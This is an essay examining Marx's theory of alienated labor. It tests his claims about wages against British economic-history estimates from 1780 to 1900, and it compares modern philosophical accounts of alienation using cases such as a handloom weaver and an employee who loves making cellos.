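Britain was the most industrial country when Marx wrote, so it is the obvious place to test his premise. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared growth in output per worker with growth in real wages (wages adjusted for prices). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and the real wage by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent. Allen named the earlier period after Engels, who described the misery of English workers in an 1845 book.

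On these figures the average British worker of 1840 was in much the same position as the weaver with 11 shillings, a little better off than before but far behind the growth in output. Up to 1840, then, the relative version of Marx's premise holds but the absolute version fails. After 1840 both fail, since wages grew faster than output. Allen points out that this new pattern emerged at about the time Engels was writing, which was also when Marx was writing his Paris notebooks. Marx had good reason to think that workers were not sharing in the growth of wealth, but he was wrong to treat a temporary pattern as a law.

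Allen's explanation of the pause is awkward for Marx too. New technology increased the demand for capital, and the profit rate rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent in the middle of the nineteenth. Owners saved and invested much of their profit. Once there was enough capital to make full use of the technology, wages began to rise with productivity. If Allen is right, the accumulation that Marx regarded as a growing threat to workers later made higher wages possible, though too late for workers who had died by 1840.

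Allen's wage figure comes from the economic historian Charles Feinstein, and it is the lowest of several. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, compares it with the alternatives, including a series by Gregory Clark and one by Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*:

| Series | Growth of real earnings, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's money wages with Allen's price index | 18% |
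| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Crafts also lowers the growth of output per worker over the same years to about 38 percent. On Clark's figures, then, real earnings grew faster than output per worker, and there was no pause. Allen finds Clark's series unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the two more optimistic series. But none of the four series shows a fall in real earnings. Feinstein also allowed for unemployment, the number of dependents and the costs of living in towns. According to his abstract, which appears in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, the standard of living of the average working-class family still improved between the 1780s and the 1850s, though by less than 15 percent.

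Crafts's main revision is to labor's share of national income. Allen adjusted wages for the cost of living, which correctly measures what workers could buy. Measuring their share of output requires adjusting wages for the prices of everything the country produced. The two adjustments gave different results because cotton cloth and other exports were quickly becoming cheaper, while the things workers lived on were not. With this correction, labor's share rose from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 60.2 percent in 1860, whereas Allen had it falling to 44.4 percent.

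The share of profits did rise, from 17.2 percent in 1770 to 31.3 percent in 1860, but the share of land rents fell from 21.8 to 8.5 percent. Crafts concludes that the new rich gained mainly at the expense of the old rich. He was writing partly against economists who had cited Engels' pause as a warning about artificial intelligence, and he advised them to look for another precedent.

If Crafts is right, even the relative version of Marx's premise is doubtful for the country as a whole. Crafts's figures fit better with what Marx says about power. The owners of capital received a much larger share of national income in 1860 than in 1770, and a worker depends on them about as much whether that increase came from her share or from a landlord's.

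Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, a paper they revised in 2024, explain the slow growth of wages without any shift of income toward capital. In the simplest version of their model the real wage is

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z/L)^α

where A is productivity, Z is the amount of land, L is the number of workers, and α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much production depends on land. Since the amount of land is fixed, each additional worker adds less to output than the one before, and the wage falls as the population grows. Output per worker falls in the same proportion, so the workers' share stays at 1 − α throughout. The full model adds capital and allows land to become less important after 1760. Bouscasse and his colleagues find that rapid population growth held real wages down in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries.

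Crafts shows roughly how large this effect was. The British population grew by 1.13 percent a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice the rate that the earlier economy could have sustained without a fall in wages. Under the old relationship between population and wages, the extra people should have reduced real wages by about 25 percent, but real wages rose by 11.6 percent. Marx should have ruled out other causes of the workers' poverty, such as population growth, before he inferred from it that their product had become an alien power.

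### Longer hours and ruined trades

Marx could have answered the more optimistic figures with his prediction that workers overwork when wages rise. In "Wages of Labour" he quotes Schulz's report that the working day in the English cotton industry had lengthened to between twelve and sixteen hours over the previous twenty-five years, as labor-saving machines came in.

Humphries and Weisdorf provide some modern support for this. Most historians had estimated yearly incomes by multiplying a day's wage by 250 days. Humphries and Weisdorf instead compared 6,800 payments to men hired by the year with day wages, to calculate how many days a day laborer would need to work to earn as much. He would have needed fewer than 150 days in the Middle Ages and well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution, so part of the growth in workers' incomes came from extra work. The number of days is only approximate,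 because the method assumes that men could move freely between daily and yearly employment and puts a standard value on the board and lodging that many yearly workers received. If it is even roughly right, the income series supports Marx on overwork, although it counts against him on poverty. However, Humphries and Weisdorf suggest that some of the extra work was voluntary, because people wanted to buy new goods.

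Average earnings can also hide how most workers are doing. In another passage that Marx copied, Schulz imagines a country where a thousand skilled workers earn seven times what they did fifty years ago and a million others earn the same as before. A careless statistician could give the two groups equal weight and announce that earnings had quadrupled.

The handloom weavers are the best-known British case. Crafts reports that their money wages rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, because mechanical spinning had created more work for them. Then the power loom arrived, and by 1830 their wages were back at 75 pence. Their numbers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Marx's description fits them much better than it fits the average worker, but only as members of a class, because the machinery and cloth that ruined them were made by other workers.

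All these estimates depend on patchy records. In *Predictive Modeling the Past*, Paker, Stephenson and Wallis (2025) examined Clark's collection of English day wages from 1209 to 1914, the largest such collection they know of, and found an average of only thirteen observations of laborers' wages per year. When they re-estimated the wages with machine learning, their results differed from the Bank of England's standard series by more than 10 percent in some decades, particularly where records were scarce. An error of that size could account for most of Feinstein's 12 percent rise between 1780 and 1840, but not for the 123 percent rise that followed.

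### What remains when wages rise

Marx rejected higher wages as a remedy. An enforced increase, he writes, would be "nothing but better payment for the slave". He adds in passing that such an increase would be an anomaly that only force could maintain. He was wrong to call it an anomaly, since British real wages more than doubled over the next two generations. But his objection doesn't depend on that prediction, because it concerns the worker's position and not the amount of the wage.

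A mill worker in 1900 earned more than her grandmother had in 1840, but she still didn't own the cloth she made, had no more say in what became of it, and needed somebody else's loom to make it. The first three conditions for an alien power therefore still held at the higher wage.

The comparison with slavery is misleading on the fourth condition, power. Better food doesn't give a slave the right to leave, but a worker with half a year's wages saved can refuse an order, look for another employer, or strike. Marx could reply that she can leave any particular employer but not employers in general. That was true for most workers, but to different degrees. By his own account, employers are powerful because they can wait longer than workers can, and higher wages, savings and legal trade unions all help workers to wait. A wage high enough to let the weaver buy her own loom and yarn would end her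 dependence on the mill, though she would still have to find customers. The product's power over its makers therefore varies with their circumstances, and one has to establish it case by case.

Of Marx's claims, the inverse relation fits the evidence least well. It was false of what the average British worker could consume, even during Engels' pause. It may have been true of workers' share of output for some decades, depending on which historian is right, but it was false for the rest of the century. A defender could cite Marx's remark that the worker's "inner world" becomes poorer. Wage data can neither refute nor support that remark, so the defender would need evidence about what the work does to people.

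Marx's strongest claim therefore does not depend on poverty. Suppose the weaver's wage had risen to 22 shillings when her output rose to 40. She would have more than twice as much to spend, and her share would have risen from 50 to 55 percent. The owner could still close the mill and sell the looms, and she would have no say.

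## Alienation from the activity of work and from species-being

Marx thinks a weaver's work at the loom is as alien to her as the cloth she makes. The mill owner's power to close the mill matters most to her on the day he uses it, but she is at the loom every other working day.

In *Estranged Labour*, Marx argues that workers could not face their own product as strangers unless they were already estranging themselves from themselves while they made it. The product, he writes, is "but the summary of the activity, of production", so if the product is alien, the activity must be alien too.

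This inference doesn't always hold. A tenant farmer may plan his own season and plow at his own pace with his own oxen, then hand a third of the grain to his landlord. He has lost that grain, but it would be strange to say the plowing was never his. Conversely, if a father orders his son to build a bookcase for the son's room, the son works under compulsion but keeps the bookcase.

Bárzana defends the step only for wage labor, and takes "alien" activity to mean activity that doesn't belong to the person who performs it. The owner lets a carpenter work on his oak only because the carpenter has sold him the afternoon. The table belongs to the owner because the carpenter's hours already did. The argument fails for the tenant farmer because he sold no hours.

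### The marks of alienated activity

Marx next asks what the alienation of labor consists in, and his answer combines four points. The work is external to the worker, in that she doesn't affirm herself in it and feels at home only when she is not working. She works under compulsion, and as evidence Marx says that people shun such labor "like the plague" as soon as nothing forces them to do it. The work doesn't satisfy a need of its own but is only a means to satisfy other needs. Finally, the work belongs to someone else, and the worker also belongs to that person while she is doing it.

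As a result, Marx says, workers feel free only when they eat, drink and procreate, or at most in their homes and in dressing up, and they feel like animals at work, which should be the most human part of their lives. He calls eating and drinking genuinely human functions, but says they become animal when people cut them off from everything else and live for them alone. Brixel, in *The Unity of Marx's Concept of Alienated Labor* (2024), quotes a plainer version that Marx wrote in 1847. For a man who weaves or breaks stones for twelve hours, life begins afterward, at table, in the public house and in bed. The work means nothing to him except as a way to earn money.

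The four marks require different kinds of evidence. Only the weaver can say whether she feels at home at the loom, but a lawyer could tell from her contract alone whether her hours belong to the mill owner.

Compulsion is harder to tie to wage labor in particular. The plague test is whether the weaver would go on weaving if nothing made her, but most people would also stop washing dishes if they didn't have to. Brixel (2023) accepts a consequence of this kind, arguing that toil, meaning labor that people don't value for itself and do only because they need its results, is essentially unfree. A smallholder who hates digging potatoes would then dig unfreely, though he owns the field and nobody gives him orders. If Brixel is right, compulsion in this broad sense is much older than wage labor, and Marx needs the other marks to distinguish the weaver's labor from the smallholder's.

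### What species-being is

The German word *Gattung* means a kind, in both logic and biology, and the term *Gattungswesen* draws on both senses. Marx adds that saying people can take any kind of thing as their object is only another way of saying that they treat themselves as universal and therefore free. He then makes the definition more concrete by contrasting human beings with animals in several ways.

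The most important difference between humans and other animals is that humans have "conscious life activity". Marx says an animal is immediately one with what it does. A beaver builds dams without distinguishing itself from that activity or considering whether to continue. A weaver can make her own weaving an object of thought and will. She can ask what it is for, do it differently, or wish she had a different trade.

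Marx also thinks that people produce more freely than animals do. Bees, beavers and ants build, but they make only what they immediately need for themselves or their young. People produce even when they have no physical need to, and Marx says they truly produce only then. People can also work to the standard of any species, while an animal builds only to the standard of its own. A carpenter, for example, can make a hive that suits bees or a kennel that suits a dog. Marx adds that people form things "in accordance with the laws of beauty".

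Marx calls nature the "inorganic body" of human beings. He means everything in nature outside the human organism that people live on, as food, fuel and clothing, or work with, as material and tools. Despite the word "inorganic", this includes plants and animals. People have to remain in constant exchange with nature or die. A shepherd's flock and pasture are in this sense part of his body. Other animals also depend on nature, but on a much narrower part of it.

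Bárzana connects this breadth with the ability to think in kinds. To light a fire reliably, people have to know wood as the sort of thing that burns, and to build an industry they have to know many materials in this way. A beaver also recognizes wood, in some sense, but it will not study the properties of soil and use what it finds to improve its dams. The kinds of things that people can learn about and use seem to have no limit.

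### How life activity becomes a means of staying alive

Marx says that wage labor exploits, rather than removes, people's ability to stand back from their own activity and treat it as an object. This ability lets them treat their activity as something to sell, which a beaver could not do with its dam-building. In Marx's words, estranged labor "reverses the relationship", so that people use their consciousness to turn their essential activity into a mere means to their existence.

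Making things is how a weaver could use her distinctively human abilities, such as judging a pattern or planning a piece of cloth that nobody has made before. But she has no loom or yarn, so she can eat only if she lets someone else decide what those abilities are for. She therefore weaves in order to live, and the weaving, which takes up most of her waking hours, doesn't count as part of her life.

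Marx adds that the worker loses her "inorganic body", his term for nature. Humans have an advantage over animals because they can use the whole of nature. But a worker who owns none of it needs an owner's permission to use it, while a beaver can cut down a tree without permission. Marx says that in this respect estranged labor turns the human advantage into a disadvantage.

Marx's complaint has to be that wage labor is *merely* a means, since people have always worked in order to eat and there is nothing wrong with that. He doesn't explain how to tell when work is merely a means. He also defines species-being by knowledge and freedom but describes its loss as the individual's use of "species-life" as a means to his own survival, which sounds like a complaint about selfishness. Bárzana tries to connect the two ideas by suggesting that "species" has come to mean society. On this reading, beings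 who are no longer bound to the habits of their biological species have to get their way of life from one another, so for them the species exists as a society. Bárzana offers this as a hypothesis and grants that Marx never makes the connection explicit. If the hypothesis is right, estrangement from species-being already includes estrangement from other people.

### An employee who loves her job

Suppose a woman makes cellos for a firm. Her salary is more than enough to live on. She chooses the wood and varnish herself, learns something from every instrument, and would keep making cellos even if she inherited a fortune.

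Of Marx's four marks of alienated work, only the last applies to the cello maker, that her activity belongs to someone else. She feels at home in her work, the work itself satisfies a need, and she would readily do it without compulsion. She also fully exercises species-being as Marx defines it, since she works consciously, far beyond what her survival requires, and by the laws of beauty. But the firm owns her working hours and the cellos, and its directors could tell her at any time to make cheap ukuleles instead, or sell the workshop.

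Either she is not alienated, and Marx was wrong about wage labor as such, or she is, and three of his four marks are inessential. *Theorising meaningful non-alienated labour* (2024) argues for the first answer. It compares Marx with the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that a practice such as chess or architecture has goods of its own, which people can obtain only by taking part in it and trying to do it well. By this standard, the paper argues, Marx's concept is too abstract, because it implies that all waged and salaried work is alienated, though many present-day jobs may lack the features he describes.

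Others think that she is alienated in spite of her enjoyment. The disagreement is about what makes alienated labor bad in the first place.

### Suffering, self-realization and appropriation

The simplest explanation of why alienated labor is bad is that it makes people miserable. Marx says that it mortifies the worker's body and ruins his mind, and we can see why that is bad without a theory of human nature. Bárzana objects that employers could then abolish alienation by making work more enjoyable, for instance by turning tasks into games or offering yoga sessions. This objection overlooks physical harm, since a twelve-hour shift at a power loom would still ruin a worker's body. But it succeeds against the view that alienation is only a feeling, because on that view a sedative would cure it.

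A more common answer is that alienated labor prevents self-realization. In *Alienation, Freedom, and Dignity*, Gilabert (2020) reads Marx's criticism as resting on two positive ideals. People have self-determination when they choose, understand and direct what they do, and self-realization when they develop and use their talents and make things that others appreciate. He lists six features of alienated labor: workers may be dominated by others, lack control over the process of production, leave their talents undeveloped, deal with others uncooperatively, produce without aiming to meet anyone's needs, or go without recognition. He doesn't think workers have to be unhappy for their labor to be alienated.

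Gilabert joins the six features with "and/or", so any one of them is enough for work to count as alienated. This makes it possible to say exactly what is missing from a particular job, but it also makes alienation very easy to find. The cello maker uses her talents and earns recognition for them, yet she has no control over what the firm sells. A self-employed plumber with plenty of work and grateful customers would also count as alienated if controlling the process of production includes controlling the price of copper. Saying how far someone's work is alienated, and in which respects, is more informative than saying only that it is.

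The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi wanted a concept of alienation that doesn't rely on a list of essential human powers. She describes alienation as a failure of appropriation, which means making one's life, roles and desires one's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, appropriation succeeds when, among other things, one "steers one's life instead of being driven by it". Her account concerns how people arrive at their way of life and doesn't prescribe what it should contain. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of her book's German original, *Entfremdung*, describes the four cases she examines: an academic who has lost control over the course of his life, a young professional who can't identify with his social roles, a feminist who can't recognize some of her desires as her own, and a character in a novel who has become indifferent to himself and his world.

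On this account, the cello maker is not alienated, because she has made her work her own. Jaeggi can still criticize some jobs in themselves, because she allows that there may be social roles that nobody could make their own. A telephone agent who must read every sentence from a script might have such a role. But the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews essay observes that Jaeggi pays little attention to alienation as an objective feature of labor, which persists however the people involved feel about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar doubt, that her cases lead to solutions that change individuals' thoughts and dispositions but not the structure of society. This limits how much of Marx's account hers can replace, because the weaver's trouble begins with having no loom.

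### Activity that belongs to someone else

Bárzana argues that activity is alienated if and only if it doesn't belong to the person who performs it. This follows Hegel's use of *Entäußerung* in the legal sense of a sale. An employee sells her working time, so her activity during that time is not hers, however much she enjoys it. On this account, the cello maker is alienated, and the misery Marx describes is a frequent symptom of alienation.

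The text only partly supports the claim that the other features of alienated work follow from its belonging to someone else. When Marx sums up alienated activity, he does describe it as "not belonging to" the worker. But in the longer passage he lists belonging to another last, as only one of the ways the external character of the work appears to the worker.

A more serious difficulty, which Bárzana sees, is that selling something is usually harmless. If nearly everyone in a society worked for wages and enjoyed it, it would no longer be obvious what was wrong with alienation. Bárzana replies that workers who own nothing have to sell their activity to stay alive, which leaves them with nothing again, so they have to sell it again. On this view, the harm lies in a process that reproduces itself and that nobody controls. This is a good answer for the weaver, who is back at the mill every Monday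 because last week's wage is gone. It is less convincing for the cello maker, who could save enough to open her own workshop. If she prefers to stay, her job shows little sign of such a process. To extend the answer to her, one would have to say that society as a whole is out of control and that she takes part in it on good terms.

### Working for an incentive

Brixel (2024) starts from a different puzzle. Marx says that alienated labor is unfulfilling, unfree and selfish, that it doesn't belong to the worker, and that it separates her from her human nature. These seem to be separate problems, and a job could have any one without the rest. The usual interpretation is that each is a way of falling short of a standard of properly human work. Brixel thinks this unites them only in the way that fever, fatigue and shortness of breath are united by being unhealthy. Brixel wants to explain why alienated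 labor has all these problems, as a diagnosis of influenza explains why a patient has all three symptoms.

He argues that labor is alienated insofar as the worker does it for an incentive and not for its product. A bricklayer's work helps build the wall whether or not anyone pays him, but it earns him a wage only because somebody has offered one to get him to lay bricks. The threat of a beating is the same kind of incentive, so the account covers slaves as well as employees.

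In notes on the economist James Mill, also written in 1844, Marx imagines people who produce what they need and barter only what is left over. Gradually they begin to produce in order to exchange, and then, he says, it becomes accidental whether they have any use for what they make and whether the work lets them enjoy using their abilities.

Brixel then derives the other features from the motive. Someone who cleans a toilet only for the pay doesn't care about the clean toilet, and from her point of view she might as well be walking dogs. Her work achieves her employer's purpose, so in an important sense both the work and its result are his. Brixel points out that people say Walter Chrysler built the Chrysler Building, though he laid none of the bricks. The cleaner's work is unfulfilling because she doesn't achieve an aim of her own in it, and unfree because she doesn't wholeheartedly endorse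 what she is doing. It is also selfish, since she takes advantage of someone's need to get paid. The definition doesn't depend on skill or variety, so a volunteer who does dull work in a nursing home because the residents need it would not be alienated.

This seems to make it too easy to escape alienation. If the weaver came to care about cloth, she would be less alienated, even if her wage, her hours and the owner stayed the same. Brixel accepts this but replies that Marx would not have thought such a change possible on a large scale under capitalism. The economists Marx criticized assumed that people in a market work for what they get in return, and Brixel adds that labor markets could hardly function if wages made no difference to what people do. When someone works both for the product and for the pay, he says, the labor is unalienated in one respect and alienated in the other.

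The argument about labor markets doesn't establish that employees work mainly for money. A nurse who works for the sake of her patients may still resign if the hospital stops paying her, because she can no longer afford her rent. Her salary makes the work possible but is not its purpose. Employers need to know only that people leave when the pay is too low, and this would be true even if every employee were like her. How many employees work mainly for money is therefore an empirical question, and Brixel acknowledges that the wider link between capitalism and alienation is empirical too.

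The five accounts disagree about quite ordinary cases:

| What makes labor alienated | Employee who loves making cellos | Smallholder who hates digging his own potatoes | Self-employed potter who makes mugs she finds ugly, for the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Lost self-realization | Slightly | Yes, if he does little else | Partly |
| Failed appropriation (Jaeggi) | No | Only if he doesn't see the farm as his own project | Probably |
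| Belonging to another (Bárzana) | Yes | No | No |
| Working for an incentive (Brixel) | Partly | No | Yes |

The potter is a problem for Bárzana because nobody has bought her hours, yet her customers' taste determines what she makes almost as firmly as a foreman would. The other writers have trouble with the cello maker, since they have to ignore the directors' right to make her build ukuleles instead. She loses nothing while the directors leave her alone, but she depends on their continuing to do so. Her cellos clearly meet the first three of the five conditions for an alien power: she made them, she doesn't own them, and what happens to them doesn't depend on her will. How much power the firm's property gives it over her depends on how easily she could find another workshop.

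### Employees who find their work useless

The anthropologist David Graeber claimed that a large and growing share of jobs are so pointless that even the people who do them can't justify them. Brixel uses such jobs as his clearest example of alienated labor, since the worker sees no value in the product. Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2022), in *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'*, tested how common these jobs are with the European Working Conditions Survey, which is based on home interviews with a representative sample of workers.

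Soffia and her colleagues left out the self-employed, which gave them 29,784 employees from the 28 countries then in the European Union for 2015. Interviewers asked how often respondents had the feeling of doing useful work. Only 4.8 percent answered "rarely" or "never", down from 5.5 percent in 2010 and more than 7 percent in 2005. Graeber had assumed between 20 and 50 percent. He had also expected the worst figures among office workers and professionals, and the survey found nearly the opposite:

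| Occupation, 2015 | Rarely or never feel their work is useful |
|---|---|
| Laborers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport | 15.2% |
| Refuse and other elementary workers | 9.7% |
| Cleaners and helpers | 8.1% |
| Business and administration professionals | 1.9% |
| Teaching professionals | 1.7% |
| Health professionals | 1.0% |

The wording of the question affects the results. Graeber relied on a YouGov poll in which 37 percent of British workers said that their jobs made no meaningful contribution to the world. As Soffia and colleagues say, that is a very high standard, since a job can be useful to customers or neighbors without doing anything for the world. Their own standard is low, because they counted employees who only "sometimes" felt useful as having useful jobs. But the wording can't explain the decline over ten years or the differences between occupations, because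 the interviewers asked everyone the same question.

In Britain, employees who found their work useless averaged 49.3 out of 100 on a standard index of wellbeing, compared with 64.5 for other employees, and the gap across the whole sample was similar. Of nearly 60 other job features that Soffia and her colleagues examined, feeling useful correlated most strongly with having a boss who respects you (0.32), being able to apply your own ideas (0.32), having a boss who encourages and supports your development (0.30) and having enough time to get the job done (0.29). The researchers conclude that people feel useless mainly because of how managers treat them, and that Marx's concept of alienation explains this better than Graeber's theory does. Refuse collectors who feel useless are a good example, since few people doubt that their work is useful.

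These correlations are moderate at best. A correlation of 0.32 means that respect from the boss accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how employees ranked on usefulness. Each employee also answered all the questions at one time, so someone in low spirits may have rated the boss, the job and life in general poorly. Soffia and her colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell what causes what.

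The survey measures only one kind of subjective alienation. It can't test Bárzana's claim, because everyone sampled in 2005 and 2015 was an employee and therefore alienated by Bárzana's definition. It can't test Brixel's claim either, since a surgeon may be sure that her work is useful and still do it for the money. It does count against the picture of the miserable worker in "Estranged Labour", at least for Europe in 2015 and for this kind of misery.

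"Occupational Structure and Alienation" (1976), an American study by the sociologist Melvin Kohn, comes closer to comparing Marx's possible causes. According to the abstract on the website For Work / Against Work, ownership in itself was at most of minor importance for feelings of alienation, while conditions that kept people from directing their own work had a consistent and stronger connection with those feelings. An employee who directs their own work may therefore feel less alienated than an owner who can't. This fits the cello maker, and it suggests that anyone who thinks ownership is what matters will need an argument that doesn't rest on how people feel.

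### Does species-being require a fixed human nature?

Calling someone estranged from her species-being seems to require knowing what human beings are really like, and many philosophers think that nobody knows this or that there is nothing to know. One of the four objections that Gilabert says have made alienation unfashionable is that the idea seems to assume human features that stay the same however people live and see themselves. The French Marxist Louis Althusser made a version of this objection famous. As an essay in The Philosopher explains, he read the young Marx as saying that humanity has fallen away from an original social essence, which a revolution will restore.

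Althusser's version is unfair to "Estranged Labour", where Marx refuses to explain anything by an imaginary original condition. But Marx writes that free, conscious activity is the "species-character" of human beings, and his only evidence is a comparison with bees and beavers.

Defenders often appeal to the sixth thesis on Feuerbach, written a year later, in which Marx identified the human essence with "the ensemble of social relations". If so, he can't have believed in a fixed human nature for long. But this answer may leave no room for alienation. The weaver's social relations are those of a wage laborer. If her essence consists only of those relations, her work at the mill expresses it perfectly and can't estrange her from it. Norman Geras, who wrote a short book on the thesis, argued that it is compatible with a permanent human nature. On this reading, people everywhere have certain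 needs and abilities, and society determines what becomes of them. This provides a standard for criticizing the mill, but it relies on the human nature that the critics objected to.

Bárzana finds a solution in the 1844 text itself, reading "species-being" as the human freedom from a fixed nature. A swallow has to fly south in winter and a wolf has to hunt, but a being conscious of its own kind no longer has to repeat what its kind does. Bárzana blames translators for some of the confusion, because the standard English edition often has "human nature" where Marx wrote "human essence" (*menschliches Wesen*). Marx used *menschliche Natur* ("human nature") only three times in the manuscripts. Bárzana also finds the idea of the sixth thesis already in the third manuscript, where Marx says that the individual *is* the social being.

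This interpretation is attractive, and it fits what Marx says about producing to the standard of any species. But it still relies on a claim about human nature, because Bárzana attributes the ability to change one's way of life to human beings in every society. This claim is thin and probably true, since people have lived in very different ways, but its thinness means it supports less criticism. A woman who considers her options and takes a job at the mill has used exactly the freedom that makes her a species-being. To show that something is wrong, one has to add that her options were poor or that other people controlled them, and this complaint about power can be made without mentioning her essence.

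Brixel tries to do without human nature. In his view, alienation thwarts an interest that people have as agents who set themselves aims and want to achieve them. The separation from human nature then follows from alienated labor and isn't needed to define it. He concedes that Marx had a richer idea of human flourishing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a doubt about whether Jaeggi can keep a thin idea of self-governing agency apart from a theory of what people essentially are, and the same doubt applies to Brixel. Someone who would rather follow orders and keep her mind free for other things could ask why she should care about directing her own work.

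Gilabert mentions a related worry, that critics of alienation will impose their idea of a good life on people who are content with another. Suppose the man who sweeps the cello workshop likes his job because it is quiet. A critic who appeals to self-realization has to tell him that he is wasting his talents, and he may reasonably answer that this is his own business. If the critic appeals instead to control, the claim is only that he should have a vote on whether the workshop closes, which he can accept while keeping the job he likes.

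### The line between humans and animals

The contrast with animals is the weakest part of Marx's account of species-being. Male bowerbirds build and decorate elaborate structures that no bird lives in. Marx could reply that these bowers attract mates and so still serve a need of the species. Chimpanzees are a harder case for him, because neighboring groups use different tools and the young learn the local ways from their elders, so their species doesn't determine what they do. Bárzana more carefully claims only that most animals, for the most part, don't discover new uses for things, which makes the difference one of degree, though a very large one, rather than kind. In *Capital*, Marx drew the line more narrowly, saying that even the worst architect differs from the best of bees in working toward a purpose of his own.

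Some human beings, such as newborn babies, can't yet make their own activity an object of thought. Marx can say that he is describing what is characteristic of the species, not a requirement for belonging to it. But then he can't infer from the description alone what any particular person needs.

His criticism of wage labor doesn't depend on the contrast between humans and animals, however. The weaver can plan her own work and the mill prevents her from doing so, and this would be true even if chimpanzees could plan theirs. Showing that only humans can plan their work wouldn't help Marx either, because an activity isn't valuable just because it is unique to one species. Only humans forge banknotes, but nobody thinks that a worker who has no chance to do so is cut off from her essence. Marx needs a reason to think that directing one's own work is good for people, and he would have found better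 evidence for that by studying workers than by comparing humans with animals.

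## Alienation from other people and the owner behind the alien power

The weaver works beside other weavers and for a mill owner, and Marx thinks wage labor estranges her from all of them. He spends only a few sentences of "Estranged Labour" on this fourth form of alienation, but it leads him to ask who holds the power that confronts her in her product.

### How wage labor divides people

Marx relies on the principle that people's relation to themselves becomes real only in their relations with others, which he also applied to the layman and the priest. A woman whose work has become alien to her will therefore find other people alien too. She may see a new worker at the mill as someone who could take her loom, while the owner sees the new worker as an extra wage to pay.

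The general principle is doubtful, because a hermit who hates digging his own potatoes has a bad relation to his work without having any relation to other people. But Marx doesn't need the principle for wage labor, because the weaver can't sell her working time without a buyer.

Bárzana reads the fourth dimension as a division between people who produce without owning and people who own without producing, and denies that Marx is talking about loneliness. That fits what Marx later says about the mill owner, but it is too narrow for his other writings of the same year. In *Comments on James Mill, Éléments D'économie Politique*, notes unpublished until 1932, Marx describes two people who each make something to exchange, and neither makes it for the other's sake. If you need my product, your need gives me power over you, and each of us tries to get the better of the other. A baker and a shoemaker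 who own their shops could be estranged in this way, though neither employs the other.

Marx also knew of workers who were not estranged from one another. In the third manuscript, he writes that French socialist workers first meet for instruction and propaganda but soon want company for its own sake. This is hard to explain if estrangement from other people follows immediately from wage labor, as he says in the first manuscript. He could answer that these workers meet after work and that he is describing only how people deal with one another in production and exchange, which would make his claim weaker and more plausible.

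### The argument for a human master

Marx next asks to whom the product belongs, if it is alien to the worker. His answer has five steps:

1. The product doesn't belong to the worker.
2. It therefore belongs to some other being.
3. That being must be a god, nature or another human being.
4. Gods and nature have never by themselves been the masters of labor.
5. The product therefore belongs to another human being.

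Marx concludes that "only man himself can be this alien power over man." He also argues that if the worker's activity is a torment to her, it must give someone else pleasure. This is false, since the owner of a mill that is losing money may be as miserable as its weavers.

Marx gives an odd reason for the fourth step. He says it would be a contradiction if people gave up more of their enjoyment to please gods and nature just as industry was making them less dependent on both. But people do contradictory things, and on Marx's own account workers build up the wealth that dominates them, which is no less absurd. He could have argued more simply that a god can't eat the offerings or give orders to the masons, so priests and kings have to do it for him, and that nature can't hire anyone, even though it can ruin a harvest.

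The second step is true by definition if "alien" means "belonging to someone else", as *fremd* can, but false if it means "beyond the worker's control". The men who stoke the mill's furnace produce smoke as well as steam. They can't control the smoke and it damages their lungs, but nobody owns it.

In his notes on Mill, Marx distinguishes giving up a thing from alienating it. If I merely give it up, he says, I return it to "the elementary powers of nature", so it stops being mine without becoming anyone else's. It becomes alienated private property only if another person takes it over as his own.

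In *The Foundation of Historical Materialism* (1932), one of the first essays on the newly published manuscripts, Marcuse defends Marx's inference. He says the alien object never confronts the worker as an isolated thing that belongs to no one and stands outside humanity. People share the objects they work on, so their relation to an object is always also a relation to other people. This is true of cloth and looms, but the smoke that the stokers share with the whole town has no owner.

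Marx also moves from ownership to power without comment. The first five steps establish at most who owns the cloth, while his conclusion is about who has power over the weaver. He is more careful in *Profit of Capital*, another part of the first manuscript, where he says that the capitalist has power over labor only as an owner of capital, not because of any personal quality. If the mill owner goes bankrupt, he loses his power over the weaver, and whoever buys the mill acquires that power. Marx promises to show later that capital also has power over the capitalist.

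That promise raises a doubt about the third step, because competition and money aren't on the list of candidates. Marx could reply that "man himself" already covers them, since they consist entirely of human beings and their dealings with one another. But a crowd pushing through a theater door also consists of human beings, and nobody in it is master of the others. The German *der Mensch* can mean either a human being or humanity in general. Marx has a good case that the alien power comes from humanity in general, but he writes as if he had shown that it is a particular person.

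### An inhuman power over capitalists too

In the third manuscript Marx seems to say the opposite. He writes that estrangement finally appears in the fact that "an inhuman power rules over everything", and that this applies to the capitalists too. Just before this, he describes a poor tenant whose landlord watches him every day and evicts him if he can't pay. The landlord is clearly a human master, but he too is now subject to something inhuman.

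Marx makes a similar point in his notes on Mill, where he says that with the development of money, the domination of one person over another has become "the general domination of the thing over the person".

Marx may have contradicted himself, in drafts he wrote within a few months and never revised. But his promise in the first manuscript suggests that he meant to hold both views, and the best case for reading them together is that they answer different questions. In Marx's account, the weaver obeys the mill owner's orders, and competition explains why the owner gives those orders rather than kinder ones.

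When profits and interest fall, Marx writes, a small capitalist can no longer live on the interest from his money. He can either spend his capital and cease to be a capitalist, or go into business against larger rivals who buy more cheaply and can bear losses for longer. According to figures Marx copies from Wilhelm Schulz, a Manchester cotton manufacturer's gross profit on a piece of calico fell from just over four shillings to one shilling and ninepence between 1820 and 1833. Manufacturers made up the loss by producing more, which led to gluts and frequent bankruptcies, and some of the ruined owners became workers. A manufacturer who wanted to keep producing at the old pace for the sake of his weavers' health might not have stayed in business long.

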